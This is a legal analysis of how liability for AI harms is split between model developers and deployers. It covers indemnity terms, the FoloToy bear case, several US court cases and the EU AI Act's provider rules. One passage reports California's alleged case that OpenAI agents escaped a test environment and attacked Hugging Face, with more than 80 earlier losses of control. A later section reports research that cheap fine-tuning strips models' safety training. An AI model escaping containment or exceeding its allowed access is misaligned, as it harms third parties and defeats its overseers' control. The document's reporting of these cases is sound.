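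One sentence in Google's general terms also denies outsiders any right to enforce the contract, so a parent could not sue Google under it for failing to use its power to monitor a toymaker. The same sentence states that the contract creates no agency, partnership or joint venture. That part carries less weight, because a court deciding whether one company acted as another's agent looks at how much control there was in practice.

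Indemnities can also affect which arguments a court hears. Under Anthropic's terms, the side that pays for the defence controls it, including the choice of lawyers. If the patient sued Anthropic and the indemnity applied, the app's maker would run Anthropic's defence. The maker's own best argument might be that the model was faulty, but it could hardly argue that while defending the model's developer.

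### When a ban passes on the risk

Google forbids customers to use the Gemini API in clinical practice or to give medical advice. Its general terms also prohibit any use in which a failure could lead to death or injury. If the medical app's maker built on Gemini anyway, it would breach these terms from the first day, which would trigger its duty to indemnify Google. The customer's duty to indemnify is therefore most certain to apply to the most dangerous uses.

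Such a ban protects the public only if the developer enforces it. Google also bars apps that people under 18 are likely to use. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that BubblePal stuffed animals and Miko robots use Gemini despite the ban. This finding comes from a March 2026 PIRG report, which found over two dozen toys advertised as running on leading companies' models. A few of these advertising claims are probably false, since NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that some toymakers misspelled OpenAI's product names or claimed to use OpenAI and Google systems together.

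If the Gemini claims are true, Google earns fees from products its terms prohibit and can pass on the legal costs if a child comes to harm. That could happen without anyone at Google knowing. It would look worse if Google had learned from its logs that it was serving a children's toy and had continued, but no published evidence shows that.

The newest clauses apply the same approach to AI agents. Google makes the customer solely responsible for what its agentic services do. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make users responsible for their agents' actions and for supervising them. It is fair to ask users to limit an agent's access and review its work, but they can't find out beforehand how reliably the model stays within those limits. The developer is much better placed to test that.

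### The bear that OpenAI cut off

The case of FoloToy's AI teddy bear, Kumma, is the clearest public example of a developer using its power over a customer. PIRG published its findings on the bear on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only the bear, but Futurism reported that it then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit. In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors bind every developer using its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them".

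OpenAI's contract allowed it to cut FoloToy off but did not require it to. OpenAI says it monitors its customers, but that monitoring did not stop the bear before PIRG's researchers bought one and talked to it. It may have caught other toymakers without publicity, so one failure can't establish how well the monitoring works. But a company that claims to monitor its customers will find it harder to argue that it could not have known what they were doing. That gives developers a reason to monitor less closely, or at least to say less about their monitoring.

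The bear was back on sale by 28 November, after the suspension, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). A version of the AFP story carried by LexisNexis reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. OpenAI could stop FoloToy from using its model but not from switching to another company's, which developers can fairly cite as a limit on what they control.

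FoloToy's web portal then began offering OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models as options. KnowTechie took this as a strong sign that OpenAI had quietly restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered when Futurism asked, and OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension. The portal's menu is weak evidence of this, because FoloToy might have been buying access through a reseller.

If OpenAI did restore FoloToy's access, it presumably set conditions, none of which the public has seen. Those conditions would show how far OpenAI could shape a customer's product, and they would help a parent trying to prove control.

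In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI toys. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026) names Mattel and other toy companies as the targets and cites OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nevertheless let business customers offer its services to minors who had a parent's consent. A child too young for ChatGPT could therefore talk to the same model through a toy, and the toymaker would be responsible for the result. This resembles a non-bank reaching borrowers through a partner, except that toymakers have no exemption from child-protection law that OpenAI could use.

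### Other ways to create distance

Companies can also separate themselves from a harm through the way they organise the business. The following structures all have ordinary uses.

PIRG got through most developers' light sign-up checks as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", and a company with no assets could put a product on sale the same way in an afternoon. A developer doesn't have to set up a shell company, as in LoPucki's account of judgment-proofing, because thinly funded customers sign up on their own. Either way, a victim can't collect full damages from the deployer, which also has less reason to be careful.

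FoloToy is in Singapore. An American family might well be able to sue it in the United States, since it sold the toy there, but would probably need a Singapore court's help to collect if the company had no American assets. Developers use foreign subsidiaries too. Anthropic's European and British customers sign with Anthropic Ireland and settle disputes in Dublin. A global company would do that anyway for tax, privacy and regulatory reasons, and it doesn't stop someone outside the contract from suing whichever company caused the harm.

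OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, modify and sell the models, which come "as is", and contributors accept no liability for damage to the extent the law allows. A deployer that offers its customers a warranty does so only on its own behalf and must indemnify the contributors against any resulting claims. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models goes further and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the models. Both licences leave testing to the deployer and give the developer no practical way to monitor a model or switch it off. After release, the developer has therefore given up control along with responsibility, so the mismatch between the two is smaller than with an API. But the developer did control the training, the safety tests and the decision to release,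 and an injured person might still blame any of those.

A company that merges with a start-up generally takes on its debts and lawsuits, but a company that licenses the start-up's technology and hires its staff usually doesn't. Courts recognise exceptions, including one for deals that amount to a merger in fact. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot company, and paid to license its models, leaving Inflection as a separate company. Google's deal with Character.AI that year took a similar form. British competition officials treated the Microsoft deal as a merger they could review despite its form, although they cleared it. The desire to hire quickly and avoid a long merger review is enough to explain these deals, even if the companies never considered lawsuits.

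### Is this liability arbitrage?

Developers have a reasonable case for terms that shift liability to deployers. A deployer chooses the users, writes the instructions and decides whether a human checks the output. The developer sells the same model to a poetry website and a clinic, and usually can't tell how much harm a mistake would do.

Pricing also gives developers a reason to pass liability to customers. Suppose two customers each pay $60,000 a year. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million injury, so covering that risk would cost the developer an average of $2,000 a year. The other has a 1 in 20 chance, which would cost $100,000, more than it pays. A developer that had to cover both would need to vet its customers, charge risky ones more or raise everyone's prices. Passing the risk to customers avoids those steps. That is a serious argument for limiting what developers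 owe, but it is also an argument for vetting. Anthropic's sign-up questions about intended use and minors suggest that at least some vetting is feasible.

The companies can also say, correctly, that indemnities are ordinary in commerce, but it is less ordinary for the customer to indemnify the supplier. Banks following the 2023 guidance seek an indemnity from the supplier, and a shop that pays for an injury from a defective product can often recover from the manufacturer. AI developers ask the customer to protect them, even where their product may have caused the injury. Customers with more bargaining power can get better terms, though the only public example is modest. OpenAI's agreement for American government buyers adds a refund of unused fees if the company discontinues a service.

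Under the working test, a standard indemnity is not liability arbitrage, because two companies that owed the same duties and could both pay would still want to agree in advance on who covers a claim. The lending cases also had indemnities that ran in the opposite direction. CashCall promised to cover the legal costs of Western Sky, the named lender, which helped reveal that Western Sky was a front. An AI deployer that indemnifies the developer takes on more risk, as expected of a company running its own business.

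The charge of liability arbitrage would be much stronger if a developer chose a deployer for its lack of assets, took most of the deployer's revenue and designed the deployer's product. It would also be stronger if the developer secretly promised to cover the deployer's losses, or moved a product to a partner soon after a new law made selling it directly more costly. Internal documents, such as the legal advice that CashCall received, could settle the matter.

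The evidence about AI toys is much thinner. It shows a developer that can cut customers off, has weak checks on who they are, and passes injury claims to them by contract. Convenience, low prices and a wish to grow quickly could have produced the same arrangement, and the evidence does not show any intent to leave injured people unpaid.

Better evidence may be slow to appear, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both send disputes with business customers to private arbitration. If a toymaker and the developer of its AI model disagreed about which of them knew the model was unsafe, the public might never hear about it. Injured people who never accepted those terms can sue in open court, where they can demand both companies' records.

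## Whom have courts held answerable for harm done through a chain of AI companies?

Courts have mostly decided whom an injured person may sue over an AI product, and seldom who must pay. In the United States, the company behind the product usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the claim. The judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim. If it would, the case continues, but many cases settle before anyone weighs the evidence.

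| Case | Company the injured person dealt with | Company sued | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | Character Technologies, a chatbot company | That company, its founders and Google | Most claims survived in 2025; settlement in 2026 |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, California | Employers that used Workday's software | Workday | Main claims survived in 2024; dispute over group claims pending |
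| *Ambriz v. Google*, California | Businesses whose phone lines used Google's AI | Google | Claim survived in 2025 |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia | Air Canada | Air Canada | Finding of liability in 2024 |
| *California v. OpenAI*, California | None; OpenAI's own agents caused the harm | OpenAI | Complaint filed in November 2026 |

Only the Air Canada case produced a finding of liability. The award was about C$800, against the company the customer had dealt with directly.

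### Google and the chatbot start-up

Sewell Setzer III began using the Character.AI app in April 2023, when he was 14. He mostly talked to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

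The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to form Character Technologies, which launched its app about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024, five months after Setzer's death, the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google also rehired the founders, hired several key employees and gave up the note.

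Garcia did not need to argue that Google had inherited the start-up's liabilities through this deal, because her main claims were about what Google did before her son died.

Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app, and Google replied that the app contained none of its technology. Judge Conway agreed that Google would not be a supplier merely because the founders had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited a case in which a generic drug manufacturer had copied a brand-name company's label, and the court had refused to treat the label as a component that the brand-name company supplied. But Garcia had also alleged that the founders first built the model at Google and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Conway accepted that as an allegation that Google had supplied a component.

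A supplier can also be liable for helping to build its part into a defective product. Garcia based this claim on Google's cloud service, alleging that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway held that this alleged involvement was enough for the claim to proceed. I don't think the reasoning would easily extend to other cloud companies.

Nearly every AI company rents chips, and the companies that rent them out don't normally decide how a chatbot talks. Conway cited a decision that a seat maker had not substantially participated in a car's design, although it had designed the seats with the car company. That looks like closer involvement than renting out computers. Once the evidence was in, Garcia would probably have had to show that Google's engineers helped to shape the model or the app.

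Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the start-up. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it, and routine business services don't count as substantial. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter over its use by the terrorist group ISIS, partly because Twitter had treated ISIS like any other user. Conway treated Google's cloud service differently because Garcia alleged that Google offered it only to highly sophisticated customers and tailored it to the start-up's needs.

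To show that Google knew of the risks, Garcia cited its internal reports on LaMDA's defects and its employees' warnings that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that Conway could not yet consider what Google or the start-up had done since 2021 to fix those problems. Evidence of such fixes might have defeated the claim before trial. Awkwardly, the best evidence against Google was its own safety research, and a company that had never studied the risks would have been harder to accuse of knowing about them.

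Garcia's claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of a benefit that a defendant unfairly kept, depended on whether Google had benefited directly. Conway held that obtaining models the start-up had trained on its users' data was an indirect benefit, which Florida law does not cover. But Garcia had also alleged that Google obtained Setzer's own data, which could count as a direct benefit. A developer that logs what people type into a deployer's app might face the same argument.

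Because the founders lived outside Florida, Garcia had to show that the court had power over them. She argued that the company was their "alter ego", which requires proof that they dominated it, that they used the corporate form for an improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Conway let Garcia gather evidence on the issue and allowed the founders to raise it again after 90 days.

Garcia in effect accused the founders of liability arbitrage. She alleged that they set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that the 2024 deal left behind "a shell of a company". But engineers often leave when their employer won't launch their product, which is a more ordinary explanation for the same facts. Garcia herself alleged that Google had encouraged the founders to stay. To show arbitrage, she would have needed evidence that Google wanted the product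 launched outside the company, such as messages about the founders' departure or the reasons for the cloud deal.

The defendants made two other arguments that could have ended the case against all of them. They argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. They also argued that the app was a service, which would take it outside product liability law. She held that it was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

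Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google's spokesperson denied the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai* also reports Google's statement that it has only a licence and no ownership stake. That statement is consistent with the order, since Google had given up its convertible note by then, but it doesn't show how much influence the note gave Google while Setzer was using the app.

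No court will now decide these disputes in Garcia's case. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, both founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement was only "in principle". The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether Google paid anything, or how much.

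### Component parts and borrowed brands

The component-parts rule that Conway applied comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow but don't have to. A related rule covers what lawyers call an apparent manufacturer, a company that sells another company's product as its own.

| Rule | Company it reaches | What the injured person must show | Defence left open |
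|---|---|---|---|
| Defective component | Supplier of the part | The part was defective and caused the harm | The part was sound, and another company misused it |
| Integration of a component | Supplier of the part, even a sound one | The supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product, which made the product defective and caused the harm | The supplier sold a general-purpose part and left the design to the buyer |
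| Apparent manufacturer | Seller of a product that another company made | The seller presented the product as its own | The labelling clearly named the real maker and the seller's limited role |

If the medical app leaves an allergy out of a summary, the patient could argue that the foundation model was a defective component because it tends to drop details from long recordings. The model's developer would answer that the model works well enough for summarising meetings, and that the danger came from using it for allergies without a human check. A court would have to decide what a general-purpose model is supposed to be good at, which is harder than deciding whether a brake pad is defective.

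If the developer had helped the app's maker adapt the model to hospital recordings, the patient could also rely on the integration rule. The rule creates an unfortunate incentive, because a developer that helps its customers use a model safely may take on more legal risk than one that only sells access. Courts can reduce this incentive by requiring more than ordinary technical cooperation before applying the rule, as the court in the car seat case did.

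The apparent-manufacturer rule mostly works in the other direction, by holding responsible the company that sells the product under its own name. Under this rule, the exam-monitoring business that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition could not easily defend itself against an injured student's claim by arguing that it only resold Amazon's product. The rule matters most in states whose statutes protect sellers that did not make the goods, because a reseller there could otherwise put its name on a product and still claim that protection.

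Naming the supplier may not be much of a defence for a deployer. Customers can learn from a "powered by" label who made the model inside an app, but the deployer still designed the finished app and is its actual manufacturer. The defence would suit a cloud company that resells a model unchanged under the developer's name.

A company is not automatically responsible for a product that carries its name. Some of the AI toys that PIRG examined advertised a leading company's model, but the toymakers, not the model developers, sold the toys. A company that licenses its trademark is generally liable only if it also takes a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the product. A developer whose name a toymaker used without permission would have an even stronger defence.

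These rules apply only to products, and Conway's ruling that an app can be a product does not bind other courts. Some legislatures have begun to decide by statute whether apps are products.

### The software vendor as the employer's agent

Product law compensates people for injuries, but Derek Mobley complained that hiring software had kept him from getting work. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

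Federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency. An agency finds workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. Lin did not let him raise that theory again.

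Mobley succeeded with the argument that Workday was the employers' agent. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin read this to cover an outside company to which an employer delegates one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software did this by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reviewing CVs.

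Lin illustrated the limits of agency with two examples. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the employer made the decision. A company that provides the email service for sending rejections isn't an agent either.

Lin's strongest argument was a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable. Lin thought Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of employer.

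Her use of the word "agent" is unusual, though. The law usually treats a supplier that its customers can't control as an independent contractor, but Lin looked at the function the customers had delegated, not at their control. She even counted their lack of tight control in favour of suing Workday, since suing only the employers would then be less likely to correct Workday's conduct. Appeal courts elsewhere had already held that outside companies could be liable in this way. Lin treated Workday's main objection as waived because the company raised it only at the hearing. She also explained why she would reject it, but a higher court could still disagree.

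Under the ruling, a foundation model's developer falls somewhere between Workday and the spreadsheet company. If a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot evaluates the candidates, much as Workday's tools allegedly do, which supports treating the developer as an agent. But the developer never offered to take over the employer's hiring and may not know that anyone is using its model for that, which weighs against doing so. Lin did not need to decide such a case.

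Mobley lost his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because he alleged no facts suggesting that the company intended the result. His disparate impact claims went forward, since they concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever the motive. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's independence can protect the people behind it from liability, because the system has no legal existence and the people intended nothing specific. Lin's decision suggests that this protection holds where the law requires intent and is much weaker where it does not.

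### What Mobley still has to prove

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" at this stage (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explained that the court looks more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence.

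On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed further claims against Workday. The company had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Lin held that it could, because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. Many AI developers are also based in California, so this reasoning could help people in other states sue them. Lin also kept a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

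On 10 November Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday, which calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that the customer's recruiters choose whom to reject. On that view, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

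This argument shows how dividing a decision among companies can protect the vendor even when the law lets people sue it. One rejected applicant can rarely afford experts to examine an algorithm, so the case against Workday may be practical only for a large group. But applicants need a common question to sue as a group, and the more each employer adjusts the software, the less applicants to different employers have in common.

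Workday also disputes the evidence, saying that nothing shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. The plaintiffs' declarations covered 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups.

The lack of data on age is a serious problem for the age claim. The comparison between employers is less telling, because most applications fail everywhere. Suppose 20 of every 100 younger applicants get an interview whether the feature is on or off, while 18 of every 100 older applicants get one with it off and 10 with it on. The software would have cut older applicants' chances almost in half. But 82 of every 100 would report failure with the feature off and 90 with it on, so their declarations would look much the same.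 Mobley's side needs interview rates by age, with the feature on and off, and Workday and its customers would be the natural source.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Even if she keeps the group together, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the tools caused a disparity and that the employers had delegated their decisions to the tools.

### Google on other companies' phone lines

Lin also decided *Ambriz v. Google*, an early case about an AI supplier to other businesses. People who had called companies such as Verizon and Home Depot alleged that Google's customer-service AI had listened to the calls without their consent. California's wiretapping law restricts outsiders from listening in but lets a business use a tool to record its own calls, so Google's liability depended on whether it was an outsider or merely the tool's supplier.

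In February 2025 Lin refused to dismiss the claim. She held that Google could be an outsider because it was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did so. Other judges have asked whether the supplier actually used the data. Under Lin's approach, a developer can be drawn into a lawsuit just because it is technically able to use customers' data, which gives it a reason to design services so that it cannot see the data. That would protect callers' privacy but make it harder for the developer to notice when a deployer is putting people at risk.

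### The company in front

Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother died in 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

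*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

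The decision is sensible, but it does not bind other courts. Moffatt did not need to know who built the chatbot, and no supplier was a party. If another company had built it, Air Canada's chance of recovering the money from that company would have depended on their contract. The ruling therefore gives a customer someone to sue and leaves the companies to settle between themselves who pays. That works well when the deployer has assets, as an airline does, but it would be little use to someone misled by a shell company.

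Blaming the nearest party can also be unfair to it. Mukherjee and Chang warn that the human closest to an AI system may be held responsible regardless of how much control that person had over it. They cite a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The example is not clear-cut, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone instead of the road. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a system that rarely needed help, and the criminal case did not cover that choice.

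### When the developer runs the agents itself

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, involves no deployer. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, over a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

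If a customer had run those agents, the developer could have pointed to the customer's instructions, the access the customer granted and the contract that made the customer responsible for supervision. OpenAI cannot make those arguments here because it trained the models, ran the tests and was responsible for monitoring them. California also alleges that, during testing, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it builds into its public models.

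The remaining dispute is about what OpenAI should have foreseen and done. California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was predictable, since OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a legal argument that supports the state. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk and does not excuse the defendant. OpenAI might reply that it took reasonable precautions against a new kind of attack, but the alleged earlier incidents would make that hard to argue.

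No court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and it wants civil penalties and court orders to make OpenAI change its conduct. It is not suing for Hugging Face's losses, which the platform would have to pursue itself.

The facts have been hard to get even when only one company is involved. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of withholding details of the other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A private plaintiff suing over a deployer's product would need similar records from at least two companies, and would have to get past a motion to dismiss before either had to hand them over.

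## Which company do AI and product liability laws make responsible?

The EU's AI Act treats one company at a time as the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, and that company must show regulators that the system is safe. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, whose rules apply from 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim compensation from several companies at once. American legislators have mostly left it to the courts to decide which company is responsible.

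The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, but it can help them win a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

### Three ways to become the provider

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and education, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent safety check. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and formally check it against the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to late 2027 or 2028, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple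 and Microsoft.

The company that first puts a system on the market is normally its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider instead in three situations. The last two examples below come from Schnurr.

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system already on sale | A reseller offers another firm's CV-ranking tool under its own brand |
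| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | A retailer buys a tool for screening applicants, adds staff performance reviews and video analysis, and uses it to decide promotions |
| Changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | A company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chatbot through an API |

The companies can avoid the branding rule by agreeing in a contract that the original provider keeps the duties. The purpose rule applies even without a technical change, so a company that uses the chatbot to assess job applicants becomes responsible for it as a hiring system.

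A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The original provider decides how much that assessment covers, so it has some control over when its responsibility ends. Suppose an employer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist in the vendor's settings. The vendor probably remains the provider if it assessed the full range of settings, but the employer might become the provider if the vendor assessed only the default. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who pays for reassessment later.

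It can be hard to tell whether a new use changes a system's purpose. A company might license a general assistant for all its staff, and people in human resources might start using it to compare candidates. If that changed the purpose, thousands of ordinary employers would become providers without noticing. If it didn't, a system that influences hiring might have no provider with high-risk obligations. Schnurr adds that the purpose rule fits AI agents badly, because an agent can start doing a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

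The rule also applies to each system separately. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's first AI system scores patients' surgical risk, and a second uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, and may miss a deteriorating patient. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, so neither has to reassess the combination.

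In the AI Act, "deployer" means only a professional user, such as the hospital. A company that sells an app under its own name is a provider. A deployer has lighter duties than a provider. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists them, including arranging human oversight, keeping the system's logs for at least six months and suspending use if the system poses a risk.

### What the original provider still owes

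When a company takes over as provider, the original provider loses that status for the system but still has to cooperate. Amendments adopted in 2026 specify that cooperation includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. In the medical app example, the original provider would have to tell the app's maker that the underlying system tends to drop details from long recordings.

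The duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Google's terms already forbid clinical use of its Gemini API, and such a clause might be enough, though no court has tested one. If it is, a developer could keep selling to a medical company that ignores the ban without having to help with the conformity assessment.

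There is a decent argument for the exception if the supplier enforces its ban. A supplier that refuses to serve hospitals should not have to prepare paperwork for them, and an app maker that needs the paperwork can choose another supplier.

Other duties fill part of the gap. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. A supplier that has banned high-risk uses would be unlikely to sign one, but its refusal would at least give the app's maker early warning that it can't comply.

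### How much fine-tuning makes a new provider?

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models but doesn't define when a fine-tuner becomes one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the danger of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models. The main indicator is whether the modifier uses more than a third of the computing power that the developer used to train the original.

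Suppose a developer trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. A specialist medical company that fine-tunes the model with 10²³ operations has used a hundredth of the threshold, so the developer remains the model's only provider.

The guidelines also set a fallback for modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and so poses systemic risk, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer might use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just too few for that presumption. A fine-tuner that knows this can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know and can't estimate it can use only about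 3.3 × 10²², which is 90 times less. A fine-tuner using 10²³ operations would be a provider only if it didn't know the developer's figure and couldn't estimate it. A developer that keeps its figures secret can thus push duties onto its customers.

A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added, as the European Commission (2025) explains. But if the model has systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

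When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers through an API, the calculation doesn't determine which of them made the modification. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the model's weights may be an important factor. This is sensible because a customer without the weights can't inspect or repair the model.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers. Its FAQ says that companies that modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as "indicative", but the FAQ presents it as the test.

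### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

A modifier can do a great deal of damage with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews evidence that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training at low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact. One team covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through an API so that it would act on harmful instructions. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

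Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study that compared techniques for improving a finished model with training it for longer. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If cost roughly tracks computing power, a typical modification would use less than a thirtieth of the computing power that makes someone a provider.

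The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and expects the number to grow. It holds modifiers responsible above the threshold because the original developer could not reasonably foresee such large changes, which suggests that the developer should plan for smaller ones. A developer that offers its model through an API can do this by screening customers' training data or refusing to host a dangerous version. A developer that releases the weights can only test beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards.

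### Should fine-tuners have duties of their own?

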